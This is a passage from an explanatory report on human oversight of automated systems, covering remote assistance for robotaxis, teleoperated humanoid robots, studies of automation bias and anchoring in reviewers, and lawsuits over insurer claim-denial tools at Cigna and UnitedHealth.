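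May Mobility gave a different reason for withholding its numbers. It wrote that companies do not count remote sessions in a standard way, so publishing the figures could mislead people. Markey's letter cites a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to "disengage" the driving system about 30 times a day, although Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. Markey found the discrepancy unexplained. The operator and the company may have been counting different events, since helping a car remotely does not always require switching off its automated driving. The risk of confusion is a good reason to adopt a common definition, but it does not justify publishing nothing.

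Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by early 2026. It credits better lane changing and avoidance. The drop suggests that the software improved at getting around obstacles, but it does not show whether the cars needed less help overall, because the share would also fall if other kinds of requests had increased.

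Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, warns in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) that measuring how often a car asks for help is counterproductive if it creates pressure to ask less. The companies did not make this safety argument for caution. Koopman thinks many robotaxi incidents happen because the software failed to recognize that it needed a person. A company could improve its published rate by making its cars request help less readily, so the rate is hard to interpret without a record of the cases in which a car should have asked and did not.

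These practices fall short of what prosecutors allege about the shopping app Nate. Waymo published an explanation of its remote staff in 2024, but it does not disclose how much they contribute, even as it tells Congress that its system is "fully autonomous". SAE's standard lists "autonomous" among the terms it advises against using.

### What Cruise disclosed in 2023

Such numbers are rarely public, but some emerged in 2023 about Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In October, one of its cars in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her while trying to pull over. The next month, The New York Times reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles.

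Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, responded that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. The company then told CNBC that a remote assistance session began every four to five miles, and that the car often resolved the problem before a person helped. Cruise also said it had roughly one remote agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. The 1.5 workers per vehicle covered operations staff more broadly, while the ratio of one to 15 or 20 counted only remote agents. Help "every four or five miles" also makes a car sound much less independent than help "3% of the time", but both can describe the same car. A car averaging 12 mph takes 22.5 minutes to travel 4.5 miles. If it has one session in that time and spends 3% of the time in the session, the session lasts about 40 seconds.

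Koopman thinks the many people who treated the disclosure as a scandal were wrong, since other companies also use remote staff, and for good reason. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, so the numbers are historical and don't show what Waymo or Tesla does now. They do show that a company can publish several measures of remote help at once, and that readers need all of them to interpret any one.

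### Is an adviser a driver?

Companies say that remote agents are not drivers because the software always performs the dynamic driving task. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman tests this claim with a thought experiment in which a vehicle steers itself along a fixed track on a public road and a person on board controls only the accelerator and brake. If she mistakes a red light for green, drives into the intersection and hits someone, she is plainly responsible as the driver.

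Koopman then changes her job a little at a time. She moves to a remote office with a video feed and pedals. Buttons marked "stop" and "go" replace the pedals. Software takes over most decisions, and eventually she connects only when the software cannot identify the color of a traffic light. She presses "go" at a red light, and the vehicle enters the intersection. Engineers discover that her button feeds into a machine-learning system, which has learned to move the vehicle almost every time she presses the button. Finally, without any technical change, the company renames her a "remote assistant" and announces that the software does all the driving.

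Koopman argues that a remote worker who was responsible before the company changed her title is still responsible afterward. He concludes that anyone whose advice is very likely to change a vehicle's behavior in a way that affects safety is effectively a remote driver and owes other road users a duty of care. The title matters because people injured in a crash can sue a negligent driver and, through the driver, the employer. If only a machine was driving, he says, they may have to bring a product liability case, which is more expensive and harder to win.

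In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco ran a red light after a remote agent gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider lost control and fell, apparently in reaction to the car, although the two did not collide and nobody reported an injury. A federal investigation has since found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on an agent's incorrect answer.

Waymo replied that its software makes its own driving decisions. In *Advice, not control* (2026), the company says that agents answer specific requests and that the driving system can use or reject what they send. In its letter, Waymo adds that the system avoids collisions without them, and that the company tests in every software release whether the system refuses unsafe paths. Markey had compared the agents to aircraft dispatchers. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former Navy pilot, answered that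 dispatchers follow a flight from beginning to end, whereas Waymo's agents may spend only seconds with a car.

The newsletter Changing Lanes defends Waymo by comparing its remote responders to air traffic controllers, who help without steering. The comparison may not help Waymo much, because pilots normally have to follow a controller's instructions, and a controller who clears two planes onto the same runway cannot deny responsibility by saying that the pilots were flying.

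Waymo (2025) also reported that an outside auditor, the certification company TÜV SÜD, had observed its program for several days and found that it followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance. The audit also examined whether the work counted as assistance or driving. It is useful evidence that Waymo trains its staff and follows its procedures. But the best practice came from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of companies that develop such vehicles, and it assumes that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions, so an audit against it cannot show whether that assumption is right.

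Koopman was less critical when the document came out in 2023. He told AutoVision News (*AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*) that the document left full responsibility for safe operation with the vehicle, and that frequent calls for help might be an economic concern but not a safety one. He now rejects the idea that remote assistants have no part in safety. His earlier view makes sense if the vehicle can catch a remote assistant's bad answer, but in the San Francisco red-light case it did not.

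Whether the software can catch a bad answer probably depends on the question. When an agent suggests a path, the car can compare it with what its own sensors detect and wait if a cyclist is in the way. The software sends a question about the color of a light when its own evidence is poor, so it has little to check the answer against, and the agent's answer is likely to determine what the car does. Waymo's cyclist example shows that the software can reject a path, but it gives little reason to expect the software to reject a wrong answer about a traffic light. If the software accepts nearly every such answer, its review of the human agent is only nominal.

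Waymo could strengthen its case by publishing how often its software rejects each kind of wrong answer. Waymo says the system "can" reject advice, but without that figure, readers have little idea how often a car acts on an agent's mistake.

Calling the agent a driver is also problematic. Koopman suggests in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a Waymo car asking for help could count as falling to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds. But a Level 2 driver has to supervise the automation the whole time and step in even when it raises no alarm, which an agent who answers one question about a traffic light does not do.

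In a later article, *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman calls "driver or not" the wrong question. He distinguishes people who operate a vehicle, supervise it, make particular decisions, respond to incidents, stand by, or do maintenance, and argues that each job carries its own responsibility for safety. On this view, an agent who says that a red light is green is responsible for that answer, just as a mechanic is responsible for badly fitted brakes, whether or not either is the driver. This version of his argument is more convincing because it does not depend on broadening the meaning of "driver", and Waymo cannot answer it by insisting that the software drives.

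Koopman also warns against blaming the agents too readily, especially poorly protected workers outside the country where a crash happened. If a company gives an agent a blurry picture and a few seconds to judge it, the company bears much of the blame for a wrong answer.

### Humanoid robots

When a remote worker operates a humanoid robot, nobody disputes that the worker is in control. She wears a virtual reality headset and moves her arms, and the robot's arms copy the movement. This is teleoperation, the equivalent of remote driving. Whether it misleads anyone depends on what the audience or the buyer has heard about it.

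At a Tesla event at a film studio near Los Angeles in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests. Elon Musk told the crowd that the robots would walk among them, but did not make clear that people were helping to operate them. Bloomberg reported a few days later that Tesla employees had remotely overseen many of the robots' interactions with guests, although the robots walked using their own software. Some guests found out by asking. In one video, the voice from a robot behind the bar admitted that a human was assisting it.

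The omission matters because a robot that pours a drink under its own control has to find the cup, judge how full it is and react if the guest moves it. If an operator does all of that, the demonstration shows only that the robot's hands and motors are good enough for the task. That is a real engineering achievement, but many of the guests probably thought the robot was acting on its own.

In December 2025, a video from a Tesla event in Miami showed an Optimus robot knocking over water bottles, raising its hands to its head and falling backward. Many viewers thought the gesture looked like an operator taking off a headset. This suggests that a person was controlling the robot remotely, but one clip isn't enough to establish that.

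The robotics company 1X was much more open with buyers of its household robot, NEO. It put NEO on sale in October 2025 for $20,000, or $499 a month, with first deliveries planned for 2026. It told buyers that NEO would do some chores by itself, and that for a chore it had not learned, they could schedule a session in which a 1X employee operated it. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch and reported that a person had controlled everything she saw it do. 1X said operators would need the owner's permission to connect, and that owners could blur people in the video and mark parts of the home as off limits.

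These arrangements give buyers the choice that Nate's users never had, but buyers cannot tell from them how much of the housework the software can do. 1X also uses the sessions to train NEO, and it could show whether the training works by publishing the share of chores that still need an operator.

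## Why human reviewers come to approve almost everything

Review can become nominal even when reviewers are careful and honest, if the company gives them a job they can finish only by approving nearly everything.

### Seconds per case

Suppose four reviewers each spend six hours a day checking an AI system that makes 10,000 decisions a day. A short formula gives the time they have for each decision:

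seconds per case = (reviewers × hours × 3,600) ÷ cases

The four reviewers have 86,400 seconds a day for 10,000 cases, or about 8.6 seconds per case, including the time it takes to open the file and click. If a proper check takes two minutes, they can check 720 cases a day, about 7% of them. They have to skim the rest or let them through unread. The same calculation applies to doctors who sign off an insurer's denials and to programmers who answer an AI agent's requests for permission.

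In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' total time. Once the work exceeds the limit, missed errors can grow faster than volume. Suppose 1,000 decisions contain 100 errors and reviewers with enough time catch 80% of them, so 20 get through. If volume doubles and the hurried reviewers catch only 40% of the 200 errors, 120 get through.

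Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. The research shows skilled reviewers becoming more lenient when they have less time per case, though it is not about AI.

Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito limits this argument to fields where anyone can submit material, such as patents, lawsuits and scientific papers, and calls the formula an uncalibrated hypothesis. A hospital with a steady number of patients may well be able to hire enough people.

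People miss a lot even when they have enough time. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and put errors in some. Participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each table after the first three, more than five times as long as the four reviewers have, and still handled only about two-thirds of the figures correctly.

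### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls them errors of commission, in which people follow the machine's bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag.

In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

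| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these percentages to clinics, because the AI was simulated. The experiment compared good advice with bad advice, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done without advice.

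A newer study from the University of Nottingham made that comparison with a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined mammograms without the tool and then, six weeks later, with it. For cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently when using the tool.

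The same readers sometimes overruled the tool. When it flagged something harmless, they correctly cleared the case 39% of the time, up from 21% when they worked alone. An alarm gives a reader a specific spot to examine and reject, but nothing points her to a cancer the tool missed. This suggests that review is weakest at catching what the tool misses, although false alarms can mislead too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable in both conditions.

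Language models can mislead doctors in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it did not stop the errors from lowering the doctors' scores.

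Other experiments have found people too reluctant to follow a machine. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes one that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two job or loan applicants 12 times. Some worked without AI. Others saw grades from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from one that favored men and Germans. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned those with the second that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

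The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those working alone favored women, while those with the discriminatory AI favored men. Yet they followed both systems so loosely that even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the result algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. Most participants would have earned more in the experiment by always following the AI.

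These professionals often overrode the machine's output, but their overrides did not remove the discrimination. Even an active reviewer can therefore fail as a safeguard, so someone has to measure what share of errors she catches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It is better to treat this bias as a risk of a badly designed job than as a fixed human trait.

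### Anchoring on the machine's answer

Most review systems show the machine's answer first and ask the reviewer to confirm or change it. This encourages *anchoring*, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people in Spain. Each read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave the rating that fit the testimony in the first two cases and the opposite rating in the third. Half saw the AI's rating before giving their own, and the rest saw it afterward.

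In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's mistake. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating when they had the chance to confirm or change it. But 67 others changed it only to "medium", although the testimony pointed clearly the other way. In a log of their decisions, these 67 would appear to have disagreed with the AI, even though its mistake had moved their ratings halfway toward the wrong one.

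In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the testimony pointed to innocence but the AI wrongly indicated guilt, participants who had seen the AI's rating gave an average of 28, compared with 18 among those who had not yet seen it.

The researchers modeled their screens on RisCanvi, a system that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there reportedly disagree with its rating only 3.2% of the time, even though just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. A high-risk rating isn't necessarily wrong when a prisoner doesn't reoffend. But the system doesn't show officials the 18% figure, which they would probably want to know when deciding how far to trust a rating.

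### Rare errors and fading attention

If the AI gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, each of the four reviewers has two or three errors among her 2,500 cases a day. Nearly every time she checks a case carefully, she finds no error. Naito, drawing on earlier research, writes that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a larger share of them.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that students who knew nothing about an AI's accuracy came to rely on it more over a single session. The study asked 175 students to classify images of imaginary tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI labeled each of the 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all of the same kind. The students who knew nothing about its accuracy made significantly more mistakes on those samples in the second half than in the first, even though they later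 estimated its error rate quite accurately.

Beck and colleagues tested for a related effect by making the first three AI figures all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. This made no difference to how well people checked the next seven, but ten figures may be too few for anyone's attention to fade.

Researchers can't easily make errors as rare in the laboratory as they are in practice, because they would need thousands of cases to collect enough errors. The AI was wrong in a third of Agudo and colleagues' cases and a sixth of Vicente and Matute's. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, deliberately used a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. We probably can't infer much from these experiments about a reviewer who meets one error a day.

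Better software can make human review less useful while making the whole process safer. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 80, leaving 20. A better version makes 10 errors, and its less attentive reviewers catch 2, leaving 8. Fewer errors get through, but a company that still counts on its reviewers to catch 80% would expect only 2 to get through.

### Errors that the reviewer cannot check

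A reviewer also needs the knowledge and evidence to recognize a mistake. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment corrected 82% of figures with a simple copying error, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of figures that broke a rule about what to count, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. A company that tested its reviewers only with copying errors would greatly overestimate how many mistakes they catch.

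Reviewers often don't learn whether they were right. Human resources and banking professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they lacked feedback on both their own decisions and the AI's. A loan officer who rejects the AI's advice and turns down an applicant usually won't find out whether that person would have repaid.

Many designers try to supply the missing evidence by having the AI explain its answer. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce overreliance when they make the answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch, but can increase it otherwise. For example, a reviewer can check an explanation that cites line 12 of a contract by reading that line, but a fluent paragraph about why the contract is safe may only make the conclusion sound more convincing.

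### Authority and the cost of disagreeing

Some reviewers see an error and approve the output anyway. Some of these reviewers, like the motor vehicle office clerk in the first section, have no power to change it. Others are formally allowed to change it but do not feel free to do so.

There is less evidence about reviewers' authority than about their attention. Gaudeul and colleagues followed their experiment with interviews and workshops involving 13 of the professionals. These participants saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When fairness and the company's interests conflicted, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common this attitude is. We would learn more from an experiment that gave some reviewers the power to stop a decision and others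 only the power to comment on it.

Disagreeing also usually takes more work than agreeing. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to supply the right figure whenever they marked one of the AI's figures as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The extra work discouraged both justified and unjustified disagreement. Participants who had to supply a figure missed more errors but made fewer false corrections, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%.

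Overriding the machine can be much harder in a workplace. If a reviewer with 8.6 seconds per case has to write a five-minute justification for each override, one override takes as much time as about 35 other cases. Fear of blame also discourages overrides. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may follow an AI against their own judgment to avoid conflict and to avoid being held responsible for an error they made by contradicting it. A reviewer can put part of the blame on the machine if she approves its mistake, but not if she overrides a correct answer.

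### Green's case against oversight policies

Lawmakers often respond to a risky algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. These policies rely on people to spot and correct the algorithm's mistakes, which the researcher Ben Green argues they often cannot do. He argues that the requirement can therefore make a flawed system look acceptable without fixing it, and make the developers and agencies responsible for the system less accountable for the harm it does.

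Suppose a welfare agency buys software that wrongly flags many families for fraud. Without a reviewer, the agency would have to defend the software's accuracy. If an official signs off on each case, the agency can answer critics by pointing to her. But if she approves every flag, the same families lose their benefits and can now blame an official who had little chance of helping them.

The experiments only partly support Green's premise, because reviewers in all of them caught some errors. His conclusion is about how institutions behave, which laboratory tests of radiologists or students cannot settle. It depends on whether agencies would have repaired or rejected their systems if they could not have promised human oversight. If an agency would have used the same software anyway, even a poor reviewer may spare a few families from its errors. Green's argument is most convincing where agencies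 rely on the promise of human review instead of testing the software.

### When checking means redoing the work

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) raises a further objection that applies to general-purpose AI, such as the language models that police forces are adopting to draft reports and summarize evidence. The paper contrasts these systems with narrow tools built for one task. Face-matching software produces a score with a known error rate, and an officer can weigh that score against facts the software didn't have, such as where the suspect was that day, without repeating the software's comparison.

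A language model that summarizes 200 pages of witness statements does analytical work that a police officer would otherwise do. The officer can notice that the summary leaves out an alibi only if she already knows about the alibi or reads the statements. She cannot be sure the summary is complete unless she reads all of them, and then it has saved her little time. Relins and Birks conclude that an organization cannot have both the full time savings of automation and meaningful human judgment over the same work.

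Omissions are hard to catch because they leave no trace in the text under review. But some output is much easier to check than to produce. An officer can look up a quotation in seconds if the summary gives its page number, and even an incomplete check will catch some errors. If writing a report takes an hour and checking a draft properly takes 40 minutes, the police force still saves 20 minutes. It cannot promise the public that check if it budgets only five minutes for it.

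Relins and Birks argue their case without reporting an experiment of their own. They recommend using narrow tools wherever those can do the job, and pausing the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until there is better evidence.

### Judging first

The main reply to these objections is that people do add something when the process makes them think for themselves. Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which people gave their own answer before seeing the machine's. In one, by Green himself and a coauthor, participants predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. They were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and then made a final one. In the other, people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal, and those who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion followed its wrong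 suggestions less often.

Agudo and colleagues' own results are less encouraging. The people who judged first did well until they saw the AI's wrong rating. After that, 43.2% gave the right final answer, compared with 34.2% of those who had seen the AI's rating first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people who judged first also did worse on the two cases the AI rated correctly. Only 35.1% got both right in their first judgment, compared with 63.2% of those who had already seen the AI's ratings.

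A trial with a language model found little difference in doctors' scores whether they or the AI analyzed a case first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US doctors diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs and listed the disagreements. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, against 75% with conventional resources alone. The trial was too small to reliably detect a three-point difference, but the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

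The AI alone averaged 87%, so the trial shows that the AI helped the doctors, but not that they improved on its answers. The trial also found that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. When the doctor went first, the AI was given her answer, and in a sample of these cases its list included all three of her initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If the two opinions are meant to check each other, each should be given without access to the other.

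These results suggest that a company should record the reviewer's first judgment and send disagreements to someone else, instead of asking her to settle them with the machine's answer in front of her. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, which would also need far more than 8.6 seconds per case.

### Warnings, training and pay

Warning people that the AI could be wrong takes much less effort, and Vicente and Matute tested whether it would make them more careful. The table shows how often participants made mistakes on the kind of sample the AI always got wrong, first with its help and then after the researchers switched it off.

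| Experiment and group | Mistakes with the AI on | Mistakes after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: told "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
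| 3: general warning, never had AI help | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, the warned groups made clearly fewer mistakes than those told nothing. In the third, the warning from the second experiment made no significant difference while the AI was on. People who worked without the AI made far fewer mistakes on these samples than either group that had its help. A warning takes almost no effort and seems worth giving, but a company should not count on it to prevent errors.

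The other remedies have a weak record. The 20-hour course did not keep the doctors in Pakistan from following bad advice. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, for finishing in the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was too small or because the participants were already doing their best. Vicente and Matute report that studies of AI explanations have produced mixed results, and that a review of many experiments found explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

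Choosing different reviewers might help more. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers measured these attitudes but did not change them, so it is uncertain whether making a trusting reviewer more skeptical would have the same effect.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends that organizations set clear rules on when to override the AI, continuously monitor outcomes, and give reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. These proposals address the lack of feedback and guidance that the professionals complained about, but the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not test them.

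Naito proposes limiting the number of cases that reach reviewers. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, a cap on the review load delayed the overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. Nobody has yet tried his design in a working institution. A company that controls its own software can use a simpler version by slowing the software down until its reviewers have time to read the cases.

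## Cases of nominal review, and the legal tests for real involvement

The four reviewers in the earlier example had 8.6 seconds for each decision. Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected. Critics say that in Cigna's case and three others, people merely approved what software had already decided. The evidence varies considerably, and only in Uber's case has a court made a finding about the reviewers' work.

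| Deployment | What people signed off | Was the review nominal? |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna's PxDx | Refusals to pay for tests and treatments | Disputed: internal records and former staff support the claim, Cigna rejects it, and no trial has taken place |
| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | Refusals to keep paying for nursing care | Alleged: patients and families are suing, and UnitedHealth says its doctors do not rely on the tool |
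| Uber's fraud checks | Closures of drivers' accounts | Found by an appeal court in 2023, though Uber disagrees |
| The Israeli army's Lavender | People as targets for bombing | Disputed: officers described it anonymously, and the army denies it |

### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If a claim is for a test that is not listed for the patient's diagnosis, software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer. Many US states require such a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

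In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. At an average of 1.2 seconds each, that would take about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. At two minutes each, they would take over 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. A former Cigna doctor said "we literally click and submit" and that 50 claims took ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

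The quick sign-off also made cheaper claims worth denying. Processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many of these claims. In 2014 it estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. Cigna added the test. The expected saving was about $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review would have cost.

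One of the rejected claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor himself, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary and Cigna paid. One reversal is weak evidence of how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so it would never have learned of most mistakes.

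Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It says PxDx speeds up payment for correctly coded claims, and that the check happens after treatment, so no patient is refused care. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little here, since a doctor can rubber-stamp a simple list as easily as a neural network's output.

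In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which Cigna filed jointly with patients who are suing it in California, the company says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" before approving a denial. Cigna calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but gives no other. Comparing two codes with a policy can be quick, so a fast review could still be a real one if that is all the doctor has to check. But such a review would only confirm that the software had matched the codes correctly, and could easily miss a patient with a good reason for an unusual test.

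Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the software, but in March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. Judge Dale Drozd wrote that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also considered a California law that allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients alleged, cannot even oversee the algorithm.

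At that stage a judge must assume that the patients' allegations are true. The ruling therefore explains what would not count as a doctor's decision, but does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. Drozd also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms covering their treatment. A patient can thus have a right to a doctor's decision even if the doctor would have been entitled to deny coverage.

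Cigna showed that PxDx was not used to deny the disputed claims of three of the six original plaintiffs. A fourth left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). That filing proposes giving the parties until March 2027 to argue whether the two can sue on behalf of other patients. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

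### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, sells Medicare Advantage plans, through which private companies provide public health insurance to older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages members' care after they leave the hospital. naviHealth's tool nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgment to stop paying for care.

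UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a different process. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients through their stay. They can approve further care, but only the medical directors, about 122 physicians, can deny it. A coordinator who is unsure whether care is still necessary passes the case to one of these directors. The company says the directors don't rely on nH Predict when they deny coverage.

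The same document says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's care. Suppose the tool predicts that a woman with a broken hip will need 17 days of care, and the coordinator schedules a review for day 16. A medical director who has never seen the prediction then decides that she can go home. He made his own decision, but the software influenced when he was asked to make it. If the tool had predicted 30 days, she might have stayed another week before anyone asked whether she could go home.

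The coordinators' incentives matter for the same reason. The health news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. Coordinators under that pressure could refer patients to medical directors early, and denials could rise even if every director judged each case independently.

The best-known number in the case is weak evidence. The patients allege that UnitedHealth knows the tool "has a 90% error rate", as Mealey's reported in *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). Their complaint bases this on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and also says that only about 0.2% of members appeal. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. That reversal rate is worrying, but people who appeal probably have the best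 cases, and the rate doesn't cover the other 9,980 denials.

A US Senate investigation found in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for advance approval of care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. UnitedHealth says its medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to deny such requests, and naviHealth changed more than the software when it took over handling these requests. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it cannot show that nH Predict caused the denials.

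In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of March 9, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins required the company to hand over documents about the tool's design goals, its use and the incentives of care coordinators. She also ordered it to produce records from its internal AI Review Board, but not the source code. She postponed the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage.

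That question is still open. On September 1, 2026, the same court allowed UnitedHealth to change its formal reply to the lawsuit (*Minute Entry*, 2026). Three days later, UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), which denies nearly all of the allegations.

### Uber's driver dismissals

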